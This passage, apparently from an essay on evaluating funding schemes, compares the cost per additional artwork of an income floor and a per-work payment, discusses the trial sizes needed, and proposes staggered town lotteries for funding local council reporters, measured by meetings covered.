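| Floor | 600 | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Payment per work | 600 | 100 | $2.4 million | $24,000 |
| Both | 750 | 250 | $13 million | $52,000 |

The combination produces 50 more works than the two schemes would add separately, but its average cost doesn't show how much the schemes differ in cost per additional work. Adding the payment to an existing floor costs $3 million and brings 150 more works, or $20,000 each. Adding the floor to an existing payment costs $10.6 million for 150 more works, or about $71,000 each. The floor might still be worth having for artists' wellbeing, but the payment is a much cheaper way to get more art.

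A trial this size couldn't prove that the 50 extra works came from the combination. If artists' output has a standard deviation of 1.5 works, two identical groups of 500 will typically differ by nearly 50 works through luck alone, and the estimate of the combined effect is even less precise. Detecting that effect reliably would take about 7,000 artists in each group. A smaller trial can still show that one scheme costs several times as much per work as another, which is usually what a funder most needs to know.

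Lotteries among individuals don't suit local news, because a whole town reads the same reports. The funder can instead pick 60 towns without a council reporter and give reporters to 20 more of them each year for three years, drawing lots for the order. Until the last group starts, the towns still waiting show what would have happened without the money. Every town eventually gets a reporter, so councillors have less reason to oppose the lottery.

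The funder should count something AI can't inflate, such as council meetings that a reporter attended, instead of articles. If reporters cover 40 of 50 meetings in each funded town and 15 of 50 in each waiting town, and each town's post costs $60,000, each additional meeting covered costs $2,400. This comparison overstates the benefit if publishers in waiting towns put off hiring because they know the money is coming. The funder can check for that by comparing coverage in those towns before and after the scheme was announced. It should also say in advance how much it is willing to pay per additional meeting, because publishers who have hired reporters with the money will lobby to keep it whatever the result.
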